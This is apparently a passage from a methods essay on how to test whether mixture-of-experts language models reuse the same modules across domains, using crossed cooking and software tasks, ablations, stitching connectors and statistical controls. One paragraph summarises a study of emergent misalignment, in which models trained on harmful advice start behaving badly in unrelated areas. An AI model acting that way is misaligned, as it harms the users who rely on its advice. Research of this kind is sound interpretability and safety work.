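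In another experiment, they kept the strings of symbols and changed only the two possible answers. They first chose heads using "various" and "successful" as the answers, then repeated the selection with other pairs. The Jaccard similarity between the original set of heads and the new one was 0.61 when the new answers were "yes" and "no", but only 0.24 when they were "cat" and "dog". The answer words alone can therefore change which parts of a model seem important.

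In the repaired tasks, "crust" and "parser" share no words with each other or with a yes/no answer. All four tasks still involve choosing an item from a list, but the crossed design makes this overlap detectable. A module that only copies the chosen item should also be active in the adding tasks, which would identify it as part of a general core.

Length is easier to fix. The draft ordering task has 25 words and the adding task has 15. In the repaired version, the two cooking prompts share a passage, and each question is nine words long. Researchers should count tokens as well as words, and vary the number of items within each kind of task.

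Differences in difficulty can confound the test because a model may process hard problems differently from easy ones. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that compresses each question into a vector to guide a language model. On a scale from −1 to 1, the vectors for two sets of competition-style math questions had a similarity of 0.57, while the similarity between one of these sets and a set of school math problems was −0.17. The gap could come from difficulty, though the datasets also differ in style. Suppose a pilot run gives 95% accuracy on ordering and 70% on adding. To bring these closer together, the ordering task could ask for the fifth of eight parts instead of the third of four, and the adding task could use rounder quantities. Testing easy and hard versions of every task would then show how much difficulty matters.

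A model can also use background knowledge instead of doing the computation. Language models have learned that pizza topping comes last, so the repaired recipe uses an arbitrary order in which the crust depends on the glaze.

### A detector for the leaks that remain

Nobody can find every leak by reading the prompts, but a simple classifier can help. As a precedent, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, trained a small network to identify a text's language from one token at a time, and it was right 79% of the time. An earlier version that could also read the surrounding tokens was almost always right, even about digits and punctuation marks that occur in every language.

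For a test of reuse, the classifier should predict the sub-problem from the passage alone with no better than chance accuracy, or 50%. A stricter check is to train it on complete cooking prompts and test it on complete software prompts. If it beats 50% there, the two ordering tasks still share some surface feature. The classifier should use only simple features, such as single words, length and punctuation, because a more powerful one might learn to do the ordering itself.

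### Vocabularies, names and decoys

The detector's task is hardest when the domains share no content words. The sample prompts come close, since cooking has "grams", "once" and "third" where software has "GB", "requires" and "3", and the quantities also differ. Function words such as "the" are harder to avoid in English, but researchers who train a model from scratch can replace the whole vocabulary with invented words.

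Renaming the items can show whether a module responds to a domain or only to its usual words. Software packages can have almost any name, so "driver [57 GB] requires cache" could become "saffron [57 GB] requires nutmeg". If a module treats this prompt like a recipe, it is responding to food words and not to the domain of cooking. Using invented names such as "velt" and "dorp" in both domains would prevent the module from relying on familiar item names.

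*Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows a useful way to vary vocabulary in steps. Each puzzle presents seven sentences that follow a grammatical pattern, and the solver must pick the eighth. At the first level, all the sentences in a puzzle use the same words. At the second, some words change from sentence to sentence, and at the third, almost all do. Training a system at one level and testing it at another shows how much it depends on repeated words.

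Decoy tasks look like the target task but require a different computation. For the cooking passage, a good decoy changes one word of the question, giving "Taken in order of listing, which part is third?" The answer is now the syrup, which the model can find just by reading down the list. A decoy for adding is "Measured out one by one, which part is largest?" Finding the answer, the glaze, requires comparing quantities but not adding them. An ordering module should be much less important for the first decoy than for the real question. If it is equally important for both, it may respond to the phrase "taken in order" or help to find the third item of any list.

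Models confuse tasks that look alike. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested language models on questions phrased like riddles but answerable literally. The models did better on genuine riddles because they looked for an inventive answer even where none was needed. Researchers should therefore check accuracy on decoys first. A model that answers "crust" to the listing question has probably mistaken it for the ordering question, so its modules can't distinguish the two.

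A different correct answer is not enough to make a task a good decoy, because a model might still solve it with the same computation. Two kinds of puzzle in Blackbird Language Matrices show the problem. The subject is the thing affected in one kind, as in "An oath breaks", and the one who acts in the other, as in "The artist paints". Both kinds use the same types of candidate answer, but the right choice for one is wrong for the other. However, both keep the subject's role from the seventh sentence to the eighth. In the first kind, for example, the seventh sentence is "An oath breaks within seconds" and the correct eighth is "An oath breaks by chance". A model could therefore solve both kinds by copying the seventh sentence and changing its ending.

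### Does the model use the intended sub-problem?

Kisako and colleagues found no shared parsing circuit, but this result is hard to interpret because their models may not have parsed anything. Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by changing one part of a prompt and checking whether the answer changes only when it should. Suppose the crust now depends on the syrup, the glaze on the crust, and the filling on the glaze. The glaze becomes the third part to be ready, but the filling still runs short. If the original dependencies stay in place and the filling and syrup swap quantities instead, the syrup runs short and the order stays the same. A model that does the right computation should change its answer about which part is third only after the first change, and its answer about which part runs short only after the second.

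The model should get credit only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. Li and colleagues scored their evidence task this way, asking each question in both directions so that the correct answer changed from "yes" to "no". The model they tested answered 77.2% of individual questions correctly but got both right in only 60.4% of pairs.

Correct answers don't show which method a model used. To find the third of four parts, it could start with the syrup, which depends on nothing, and follow the chain forwards. It could also find the last part, the filling, by checking which part nothing else depends on, and then look up what the filling depends on. Both methods give "crust". If a model used the first method for recipes and the second for software, the tasks would share an abstract description but not an algorithm, so using separate modules for them would not be duplication.

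Longer chains help distinguish the methods. In a chain of eight, finding the seventh item takes six steps forwards from the start but one step back from the end. If accuracy falls steadily with distance from the start in both domains, the model probably works forwards in both.

A more direct test is to look for the intermediate results. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports that a model solving two-step tasks identified the unstated intermediate concept and then used it. In the cooking task, the intermediate result is that the glaze comes second. Researchers could replace the model's internal representation of this result with one for the crust. A model that works forwards should then answer "filling", because the filling depends on the crust. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) provides algorithmic tasks that each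 have several known solution strategies, and a method for identifying which strategy a model uses.

A model may use different circuits even for the same calculation. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (De Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) compared arithmetic written in digits with three versions written in words. Models almost always got a problem in words wrong when they did not use their circuit for digits, and sometimes got it wrong even when they did. A test of reuse should therefore analyze correct and incorrect answers separately. Otherwise, low average reuse could mean either that the model has two modules for ordering or that it has one and often fails to use it.

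### An existing set of crossed tasks

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers simpler materials. To study the order in which models learn skills, the researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word in capitals, and 38 composite tasks that mostly chain simple ones together. One composite task turns "run" into "RUNNING", which requires finding the "-ing" form and putting it in capitals. Another turns "hello" into "BONJOUR", which requires translating the word into French and putting it in capitals.

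Eighteen of the composite tasks combine each of six first steps (the "-ing" form, the plural and four directions of translation) with each of three spelling changes (capitals, lower case and reversal). The first steps stand in for domains, and the spelling changes are the sub-problems. The models almost never solved the reversal tasks, which leaves 12 for studying reuse. In those 12, capital letters reveal the sub-problem, because they appear in the answer to one and in the input to the other.

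The researchers built each task from known parts, but they don't claim that models divide the work in the same way. Their results support this caution. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a composite task no earlier than either of its parts, as one would expect. They learned the composite before one part in 19 cases and before both parts in 3. Those 3 cases all involved finding a first letter. The simple version of that task uses a whole sentence, which may be harder than finding the first letter of a single word. But a model might also solve a composite task directly, without using the parts in its description.

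### Training conditions to compare

Researchers can test an existing language model with these materials, but they don't know what it learned from its training text. If they train small models from scratch, they can control what the models learn. The models in the Routing Testbed had 270 million parameters, of which 50 million were active for each token, and Falke and colleagues trained 98 configurations. An experiment with several conditions and repeated runs is therefore feasible.

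The first comparison is between models trained on both domains and models trained on one domain each. Separately trained models can't share a module, so the similarity between their ordering modules is a baseline for duplicated structure. If joint training encourages reuse, the ordering modules within a joint model should be more similar than this baseline.

Researchers should also vary capacity, since Csordás and colleagues found that sharing rose when a network ran out of free weights. To choose the sizes, they could train on cooking alone and shrink the experts until accuracy falls, which would give the approximate size of one ordering module and one adding module combined. The scarce condition would have only slightly more capacity than that, and the ample condition would have enough for several copies of each module.

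Giving the two domains separate vocabularies removes leaks, but it could also prevent the reuse that the test is meant to detect. Csordás and colleagues' networks learned addition twice when the inputs and outputs were separate. The best solution is to run two versions of the test, one with ordinary English in both domains and one in which each domain has its own tokens and its own input and output weights. Reuse in the second version would be especially convincing, but finding none there would be weak evidence about models trained on English.

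Comparing a modular model with a dense model, which has no experts, shows whether modules help at all. If a mixture-of-experts layer runs 4 of 32 experts with 1,000 neurons each, a dense layer with equal compute has 4,000 neurons, and one with the same number of parameters has about 32,000. Both are worth training, as is a model whose routing follows a fixed rule. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, note that systems that learn their own routing often do worse than both fixed-routing systems and dense models with as many parameters. In their robot study, Shah and colleagues started the modular and dense versions from the same pretrained model and trained both for 20,000 steps with identical settings. The two did about equally well, so the modular version's specialization brought no clear performance gain.

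Finally, some models should train without one combination, such as ordering in software, and then be tested on it. The other three combinations are connected in the sense of Schug and colleagues' theorem, so a suitable modular solution could handle the missing one. But software passages in the repaired prompts always mention prerequisites, and if no software question is about order, the model never has to read them and may learn to ignore them. It could then fail because it doesn't understand "requires", even if it has a reusable ordering module. Adding a lookup task, such as "Name the package that the parser requires," would teach it to read prerequisites without putting anything in order. With more domains and sub-problems, each model could train without several combinations, and these could differ between models.

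### Controls with a known answer

Before testing an ordinary model, researchers should try their method on one model that has to share a module and one that can't. The Routing Testbed shows how to build such controls. Falke and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including German, Korean and Arabic. Each model had 32 experts and used four per token, so every language could have its own group of four. To create a model with this arrangement, which they call a reference router, the researchers masked the router's scores:

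$$\tilde r_j = \begin{cases} r_j & \text{if expert } j \text{ belongs to the token's group,} \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An expert with a score of minus infinity never runs. The reference router served as a standard for judging routers that learn on their own. The study measured routing purity, which is the largest share of an expert's tokens that comes from any one language, averaged over the experts. An expert whose tokens are 70% Korean scores 0.7.

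Routing every token by its language produced the worst predictions of all, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language. The best predictions came from routing by language only the half of the tokens that the classifier could identify most confidently and letting the router choose for the rest. This version outperformed every learned router tested.

The known answer in the testbed is domain clustering, with languages as the domains. A test of reuse needs different groups. With 16 experts and four per token, the masks could be:

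| Control | Cooking: order | Cooking: add | Software: order | Software: add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to share | 1–4 | 5–8 | 1–4 | 5–8 |
| Forced not to share | 1–4 | 5–8 | 9–12 | 13–16 |

Researchers would then have to measure purity twice, by sub-problem and by domain. In the first control, an expert for ordering would receive only ordering tasks, half from each domain, so its purity would be 1 by sub-problem and 0.5 by domain. The second control uses twice as many experts, so researchers should also train a version with experts half the size.

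*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is a precedent for forced separation. It proves that a transformer with one mixture-of-experts layer can give each task its own expert, for tasks such as completing "Paris is in" or "Hindi is spoken widely in". In the paper's experiments, adding a training term that gives the router information about the tasks matched tasks to experts much more clearly than standard training did. But the construction selects the expert by the sentence's wording, so it would fail the leak test described above.

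Masks control which experts run, but attention layers still process both domains, so a model forced to use separate experts could do its ordering with shared attention heads. Using two separate models avoids this. Forcing both domains through experts 1 to 4 doesn't guarantee shared structure either, because those experts could contain one set of neurons for recipes and another for software. A more reliable control would be to train an ordering module on meaningless symbols, freeze its weights, and make it the only route from the passage to the answer in both domains. The rest of the model would have to learn to translate recipes and package lists into a form the module can use. If a method finds no shared structure in this model, it can't be trusted to detect reuse in an ordinary one.

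## Measuring reuse and deciding between the explanations

Researchers can measure reuse on the crossed cooking and software tasks in four ways: comparing the experts that the tasks use, removing some of those experts, swapping modules between domains, and testing a combination that the model never trained on. The cooking and software results below are invented to show the arithmetic, but results from named studies are real.

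### Step 1: compare the most-used experts

Suppose each layer has 64 experts, and researchers list the eight that the model uses most on each task. If the lists were random, each expert on one list would have a one-in-eight chance of being on another, so two lists would share one expert on average, an overlap of 12.5%. Two random lists share three or more experts about 5% of the time, so that much overlap in one layer is weak evidence of reuse, and researchers should average the overlap over many layers.

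The four tasks form six pairs. Two pairs share only a domain, such as ordering and adding in cooking. Two share only a sub-problem, such as ordering in cooking and ordering in software. The other two share neither. The table gives the average overlap for each kind of pair in three imaginary models. Subtracting the "neither" overlap from the "same domain only" overlap gives the domain effect, and subtracting it from the "same sub-problem only" overlap gives the sub-problem effect.

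| Model | Same domain only | Same sub-problem only | Neither | Domain effect | Sub-problem effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 18% | 42 points | 2 points |
| B | 25% | 55% | 18% | 7 points | 37 points |
| C | 70% | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 2 points |

Model A divides its experts by domain, which fits domain clustering but also fits duplicated structure if the cooking experts and the software experts each include their own copy of the ordering method. If those copies shared no experts with any other task, all three overlap columns would instead show about 18%. Model B fits structural reuse if the researchers have fixed the leaks that would let it sort by words or layout. Model C has a general core.

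Comparing Model C with chance would be misleading, because its 70% is far above 12.5% and also above Model B's 55%. Real models can have a core of this kind. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) describes a method that uses a sample of text to pick eight experts in each layer. When the samples came from different domains, an average of 4.33 of the eight experts were the same for every domain. The experts picked for any two domains would therefore overlap by about 54% or more on average, however little the domains had in common.

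Researchers also need to estimate the maximum possible overlap, which they can do by splitting the prompts for each task in half and making a list from each half. If two lists for the same task overlap by only 65%, Model B's 55% across domains is close to the maximum. Its sub-problem effect is then 37 of a possible 47 points, or 79%.

### Step 2: remove the experts

A router may often select an expert that contributes little. *What Gets Activated* (2026) therefore distinguishes domain experts, which the router tends to select for a subject, from driver experts, which change the model's performance on that subject when researchers disturb them. Comparing lists of selected experts can't identify the drivers, so the next step is ablation.

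In Model B, researchers use only the cooking-order prompts to choose experts, then remove those experts while the model does the software tasks. As a control, they remove the same number of other experts that the model uses about as often. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Removed experts | Package ordering | Package adding |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen on cooking-order prompts | 30 | 5 |
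| Equally common experts | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | 26 | 1 |

The difference of differences is

$$(30 - 4) - (5 - 4) = 25 \text{ points}.$$

Subtracting the control removes the damage that any equally common experts would cause. Subtracting the result for adding removes damage that affects software tasks in general. For example, if ordering were simply more fragile than adding, removing the control experts might lower the score by 22 points on ordering and 4 on adding. The same losses of 30 and 5 would then leave a difference of only (30 − 22) − (5 − 4) = 7 points.

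The control experts should come from the same layers as the chosen experts, and the model should use them about as often on the software tasks. Random experts are too weak a control because many are barely active. If the chosen experts form a general core, the model may use them so often that no others match, but the comparison between ordering and adding still helps. Removing the chosen experts might lower scores on both software tasks by 30 points in Model C and by 5 points in Model A.

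Researchers should also run the test in reverse, using the package-ordering tasks to choose experts and then removing those experts during the cooking tasks. Removing experts chosen using addition tasks should mainly affect addition. If removal has an effect across domains in only one direction, one domain's method may be part of the other's, as with the one-way circuits that Rai and colleagues found.

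A loss of 30 points is easier to interpret when compared with the loss from removing experts chosen using the package-ordering task. Li and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their study of how models weigh evidence. Removing heads chosen using written reports lowered performance on new reports by 15.2 points, while removing heads chosen using strings of symbols lowered it by 8.2. After subtracting the loss from removing random heads, the loss from removing the symbol heads was about half that from removing the report heads.

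The type of error also matters. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) selects attention heads using one dataset and removes them during six others. In three Llama models, accuracy fell almost to zero on three of those six datasets, including RTE, whose questions have only two possible answers. Guessing would score about 50%, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers. Similarly, in the cooking and software tasks, accuracy far below 25% on lists of four items would suggest that the removed experts help to produce the right kind of answer rather than put the items in order.

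### Step 3: exchange modules between domains

In Model A, the cooking experts and software experts may contain copies of the same ordering method, or they may handle order in unrelated ways. To find out, researchers can replace the experts that the model uses for package ordering with its cooking-order experts and check whether it can still order packages. The simplest way is to override the router so that it sends software tokens to the cooking-order experts.

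A direct exchange worked in a study of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on harmful advice in one subject starts to behave badly in others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of a language model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations. Three attention heads were among the five highest-ranked in every copy. The researchers replaced these heads' outputs in one copy with the outputs from another, and measured the effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers:

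$$\text{recovery} = \frac{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{removed}}}{S_{\text{normal}} - S_{\text{removed}}}.$$

Here $S_{\text{normal}}$ is the preference with the copy's own heads, $S_{\text{donor}}$ is the preference with the other copy's heads, and $S_{\text{removed}}$ is the preference with the heads of the original, untrained copy. Average recovery ranged from 0.59 to 1.19, so the donated heads had similar effects despite being trained on different subjects. Putting a copy's own outputs back gave a recovery of 1, as it should. But the test used only nine prompts, and all three copies came from the same model, so the heads may have had much in common before the training on bad advice.

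Direct exchanges also need a control for other information that moves with the module. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found a set of heads in a Qwen model that seemed responsible for adding and subtracting clock times. Removing the set did much more damage to these problems than to others. Restoring the activity of its most important head while the model processed the question repaired 82% of the damage from removing that head. Quirke then moved activity from an addition problem into a subtraction problem, which raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. In the control, activity from a source problem with the same computation as the target raised it by even more, 1.338, so the heads had carried over general information about the prompt and not the operation.

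### Matching internal coordinates

A direct exchange can fail even if two modules do the same computation, because they may represent the results differently. Suppose the ordering modules for cooking and software each calculate an item's position and the number of items that depend on it. For an item in third place with one dependent, the cooking module outputs (3, 1) and the software module outputs (1, 3). If researchers put the cooking module into the software pathway, later layers would process the item as if it were first and had three dependents. Switching the two numbers would fix this.

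Matching is easiest when two copies differ only in the order of their parts. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) aligns two models by matching their experts, then the neurons within each matched pair. After this reordering, blends of the two models' weights still had low error. Modules from different domains probably need a more flexible connector than reordering, because each may spread its result over many numbers.

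Researchers call it stitching when they join parts of networks with a connector, usually a linear map. The crossed design helps here because one specification produces both a recipe and a package list. Let $c_k$ and $s_k$ be the hidden states for specification $k$ in cooking and in software, taken at corresponding tokens, and let $m_c$ and $m_s$ be the two ordering modules. One connector, $A$, translates software states into cooking states, and another, $B$, translates the cooking module's output back:

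$$\min_A \sum_k \|A s_k - c_k\|^2, \qquad \min_B \sum_k \|B\, m_c(c_k) - m_s(s_k)\|^2.$$

The software pathway then uses $B\,m_c(A s)$ instead of $m_s(s)$. If the cooking module contains the same computation, the model should be able to order packages that the researchers did not use to fit the connectors.

This last condition is essential. If a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, a connector with a constant term has 2,049 adjustable numbers for each number it outputs, so it can generally fit 2,000 pairs perfectly even if the two items in each pair are unrelated. Researchers therefore need many more than 2,000 pairs, or a connector with fewer adjustable numbers.

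### Connectors that do the work themselves

A connector can also be trained to produce correct answers rather than to match the second module's normal activity, but this is riskier. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, successfully stitched clusters of random noise into image classifiers. They also joined a network trained only to recognize colors to one trained only to recognize handwritten digits. They trained and tested the connector on patches of color, with one color for each of the ten digits. The combination was 100% accurate, while the digit network had scored 99.0% on real digits. The connector only had to turn each color into activity that triggered one of the ten answers, so its success didn't mean that the two networks used similar information.

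*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2024) compared the two ways of training a connector by stitching layers of an image classifier to other layers of the same classifier. As a basic check, each layer should be most similar to itself. Connectors trained for accuracy gave this result only 64% of the time in one type of network and 24% of the time in transformers, while connectors that matched activity directly gave it every time. The connectors trained for accuracy often produced activity unlike anything the receiving layers normally get, even though the answers were still correct.

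Direct matching also has weaknesses. When Balogh and Jelasity compared separately trained transformers, functional direct matching picked the corresponding layer only 12% of the time, little better than chance with 12 layers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, point out that direct matching can be too strict because it penalizes differences that have no effect on later layers.

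Their own method adjusts random noise until the first network represents it almost exactly as it represents a real image, then trains the connector on that noise. If the second network depends on details that the first ignores, it responds differently to the noise and the image, so a connector trained on the noise should do worse on real images. For the ordering tasks, researchers could look for prompts that the cooking module represents almost identically, such as recipes that differ only in quantities. If the software module uses quantities as a shortcut to the order, a connector trained on such prompts should transfer poorly.

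Another control measures what the connector can learn by itself. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a network with random weights for this purpose. Applied to Model A, the exchange might give these invented results:

| What replaces the package-ordering experts | Accuracy on package ordering | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0% |
| Cooking-order experts, without connectors | 54% | 10% |
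| Cooking-order experts, with connectors | 82% | 80% |
| Other common cooking experts, with connectors | 56% | 15% |
| Cooking-order experts with shuffled weights, with connectors | 54% | 10% |
| The original experts | 90% | 100% |

This would be good evidence of duplicated structure, because the cooking-order experts could perform the task once their coordinates matched, and the controls would show that the connectors can't perform it alone. If every row with connectors reached about 80%, the connectors themselves would be performing the task. If none passed 56%, the cooking experts would probably lack an equivalent ordering method, which would favor domain clustering.

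Researchers disagree somewhat about what a failure means. Balogh and Jelasity treat the failure of a connector trained for accuracy as evidence that two representations differ, since such connectors succeed so easily. Smith and colleagues object that training may have missed a good connector. Researchers can partly settle this by testing the same procedure on two copies of an ordering module deliberately put into different coordinates. If the procedure finds the match between those copies, a failure elsewhere is much stronger evidence of a difference.

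### Step 4: test the missing combination

A model that learned ordering only in cooking, not in software, needs to be compared with two others, one trained on all four combinations and one never trained on ordering. Suppose the model trained on all four gets 90% of package-ordering questions right, the one never trained on ordering gets 30%, and the one that learned ordering only in cooking gets 78%. The cooking-only model has gained (78 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 80%, of the benefit of direct training.

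Researchers should then remove the cooking-order experts to test whether this success depends on a shared module. If accuracy falls to 34%, and removing the control experts lowers it by only a few points, the model was using the cooking-order experts for packages. If accuracy barely changes, the transfer probably depends on something else, such as attention heads.

If the model fails, it may have a suitable module that its router doesn't select, as in Ostapenko and colleagues' experiment. Researchers can test this by sending the tokens to the cooking-order experts by hand. If the model's score then rose from 35% to 75%, that would mean the experts work in both domains but the router fails to use them in one.

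Success on a missing combination doesn't prove that the complete model reuses its ordering module. Leaving out package ordering also prevents the model from learning a second copy of that module, so the overlap, removal and exchange tests have to include the complete model.

### Domains are the units

A test with six domains, 500 prompts per domain and 100 tokens per prompt includes 300,000 tokens but only six domains, and the question is whether the same modules serve different domains. Prompts about cooking share vocabulary and many other features, so another cooking prompt adds less information than a prompt from a new domain.

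The design effect shows how much this matters. According to *GYROval* (2026), with $n$ observations per group and a correlation of $\rho$ within groups, it is

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(n - 1).$$

Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. With 500 prompts in each of six domains and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is about 26, so the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 116 independent prompts. Doubling the prompts per domain raises this only to 118, while doubling the number of domains raises it to 231.

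Ignoring the groups makes results look too certain. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran each of 15 tasks five times and calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks. Intervals that treat every attempt as independent are typically about 1.5 times narrower. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) reports that simple standard errors are too small by a factor of three or more in some evaluations.

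Overlap is also measured between pairs of domains, and those pairs are not independent. Eight domains form 28 pairs, so if the cooking prompts are unusual, all seven pairs that include cooking are affected. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013, *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*) simulated data of this kind and found that methods that ignore this dependence grossly understate the uncertainty. Their correction was reliable with about 50 to 100 units, but most tests of reuse will have far fewer domains.

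A permutation test is more practical with few domains. Researchers swap the labels "ordering" and "adding" within some of the domains, recalculate the sub-problem effect, and check how often the swapped labels give an effect at least as large as the correct ones. With only cooking and software, there are two distinct ways to match the tasks, so the correct one would give the larger effect half the time by luck. With six domains there are 32 ways, and the chance falls to 1 in 32, or about 3%. The four-task example can therefore illustrate the method, but a real test needs at least six domains to reach the usual 5% standard this way. Aronow and colleagues note that permutation tests don't provide confidence intervals, so researchers should also publish the result for each domain.

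Testing many domains in one trained model shows how that model divides the work, but another training run might divide it differently. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025) similarly separates two sources of variation in multilingual tests: repeated runs in one language and differences between languages. Repeating the tests on several models trained from different random starting weights would show whether reuse is typical of an architecture.

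### Select on one half, test on the other

If researchers choose the eight experts that seem most important and measure their importance on the same prompts, they will overestimate it, because some of those experts made the list partly by luck. Researchers should therefore choose experts on one half of the data and test them on the other. Both versions of a specification should be in the same half. Otherwise, a connector might be tested on a package list after being fitted to the matching recipe. Using new wordings makes the test stricter. Li and colleagues chose their heads with one set of phrases and tested them with another.

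*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* is a good example to follow. The study used half of its documents to find experts that hold an unusually large share of the neurons important to only one domain. In the other half, the router sent these experts a larger share of the tokens from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. The researchers had already fixed the list of experts, so they couldn't have chosen it to fit the second half.

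Testing many layers or sub-problems also creates false positives. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one on average will be significant even if there is no real effect. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for every comparison it runs, not only the ones researchers choose to report.

Researchers should set the thresholds before they see the results. For the cooking and software test, they might require a sub-problem effect of at least 15 points, a difference of differences of at least 10 points, and an exchange that recovers at least half of the lost accuracy and at least twice as much as any control. They can check these thresholds on the two control models. The model that has to share a module should pass, and the model that can't share one should fail.

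The study of Command A+ shows how much a result can depend on a threshold. Under the rule Salomone and colleagues had registered in advance, the Spanish experts passed by 0.002 nats and the code experts failed by 0.009. When the researchers repeated the test on a version of the model with more precise weights, Spanish failed too. Arabic passed every time. Reporting only passes and failures would hide the difference between Arabic's clear result and Spanish's near tie.

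### What a null result can mean

If removing the cooking-order experts has no effect on package ordering, the model may still reuse structure. When researchers block an expert, the router runs the next one on its list, which may be able to do the same job, so they should remove experts in growing numbers to see where performance breaks down. Salomone and colleagues blocked up to 32 of the experts that Command A+ used most widely, and accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell gradually, by only about 11 points. A general core may therefore matter less than the routing records suggest.

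Researchers may also have tested the wrong unit. The shared part could be a few neurons inside an expert, a set of attention heads or, as Schug and colleagues' theory allows, a combination of modules that removing any single module would not reveal. Repeating the test on neurons and attention heads would help, as long as these extra tests are planned in advance.

The choice of measure can hide an effect too. When Salomone and colleagues removed the experts linked to code, Command A+ solved as many of 60 programming problems as before, but its prediction error on the text of coding problems rose by 1.29 nats, more than for any other skill. With only 60 problems, the test could have missed a small loss in problem-solving.

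That is an example of low power, which means a test is too small to detect a plausible effect. A confidence interval shows whether this is a concern. Suppose the difference of differences is 3 points. If the interval runs from −2 to 8, the test rules out an effect of 25 points but not a small one. If it runs from −20 to 26, the test provides almost no evidence about reuse.

A null result is more convincing when the same test finds an effect elsewhere. Engmann and colleagues found that none of their four measures reliably predicted the damage from removing an expert. They then ran the same test, on the same number of tokens, using the router's weight for each individual token, and this did predict the damage in the last layer of OLMoE. Their method could therefore detect an effect of that size, although they acknowledge that it could have missed smaller ones.

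A null result sometimes means that the test failed. In part of his study, Quirke counted a zero as evidence only if the model could do the task and the intervention passed several checks, and he discarded the other zeros as invalid. For the cooking and software tasks, a null result should count only if the model solves both ordering tasks, the method finds the shared module in the control model, and the confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter.

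### From results to explanations

The table lists typical patterns for a model trained on all four combinations. The column on the missing combination describes a second model of the same design, trained on every combination except ordering in software.

| Highest overlap | Tasks that suffer without the cooking-order experts | Exchange between domains | Missing combination | Most likely explanation |
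|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | Both cooking tasks | Fails, though the method works on known copies | Fails | Domain clustering |
| Same domain, or no clear difference | Cooking ordering, perhaps also cooking adding | Works with connectors, while the controls fail | Usually fails | Duplicated structure |
| Same wording or layout | Tasks with that wording or layout | Depends on wording or layout | Fails in a new layout | Clustering by words or format |
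| High for every pair | All four tasks | Uninformative, since the domains already share experts | May work | General core |
| Same sub-problem | Ordering in both domains | Unnecessary, since the domains already share experts | Works | Structural reuse |
| Same sub-problem | Ordering in both domains | Unnecessary | Fails, but works when researchers select the experts | Structural reuse, with a router that doesn't extend it to new combinations |
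| Same domain and same sub-problem, both above "neither" | Ordering in both domains, and cooking adding to a lesser extent | Works for some experts | Works in part | A mixture of reuse and domain clustering |
| No clear difference | None | Uninformative | Works | Sharing in another unit, such as attention heads, or among redundant experts |
| No clear difference | None, with wide confidence intervals | Fails, and also fails on known copies | Unclear | No conclusion |
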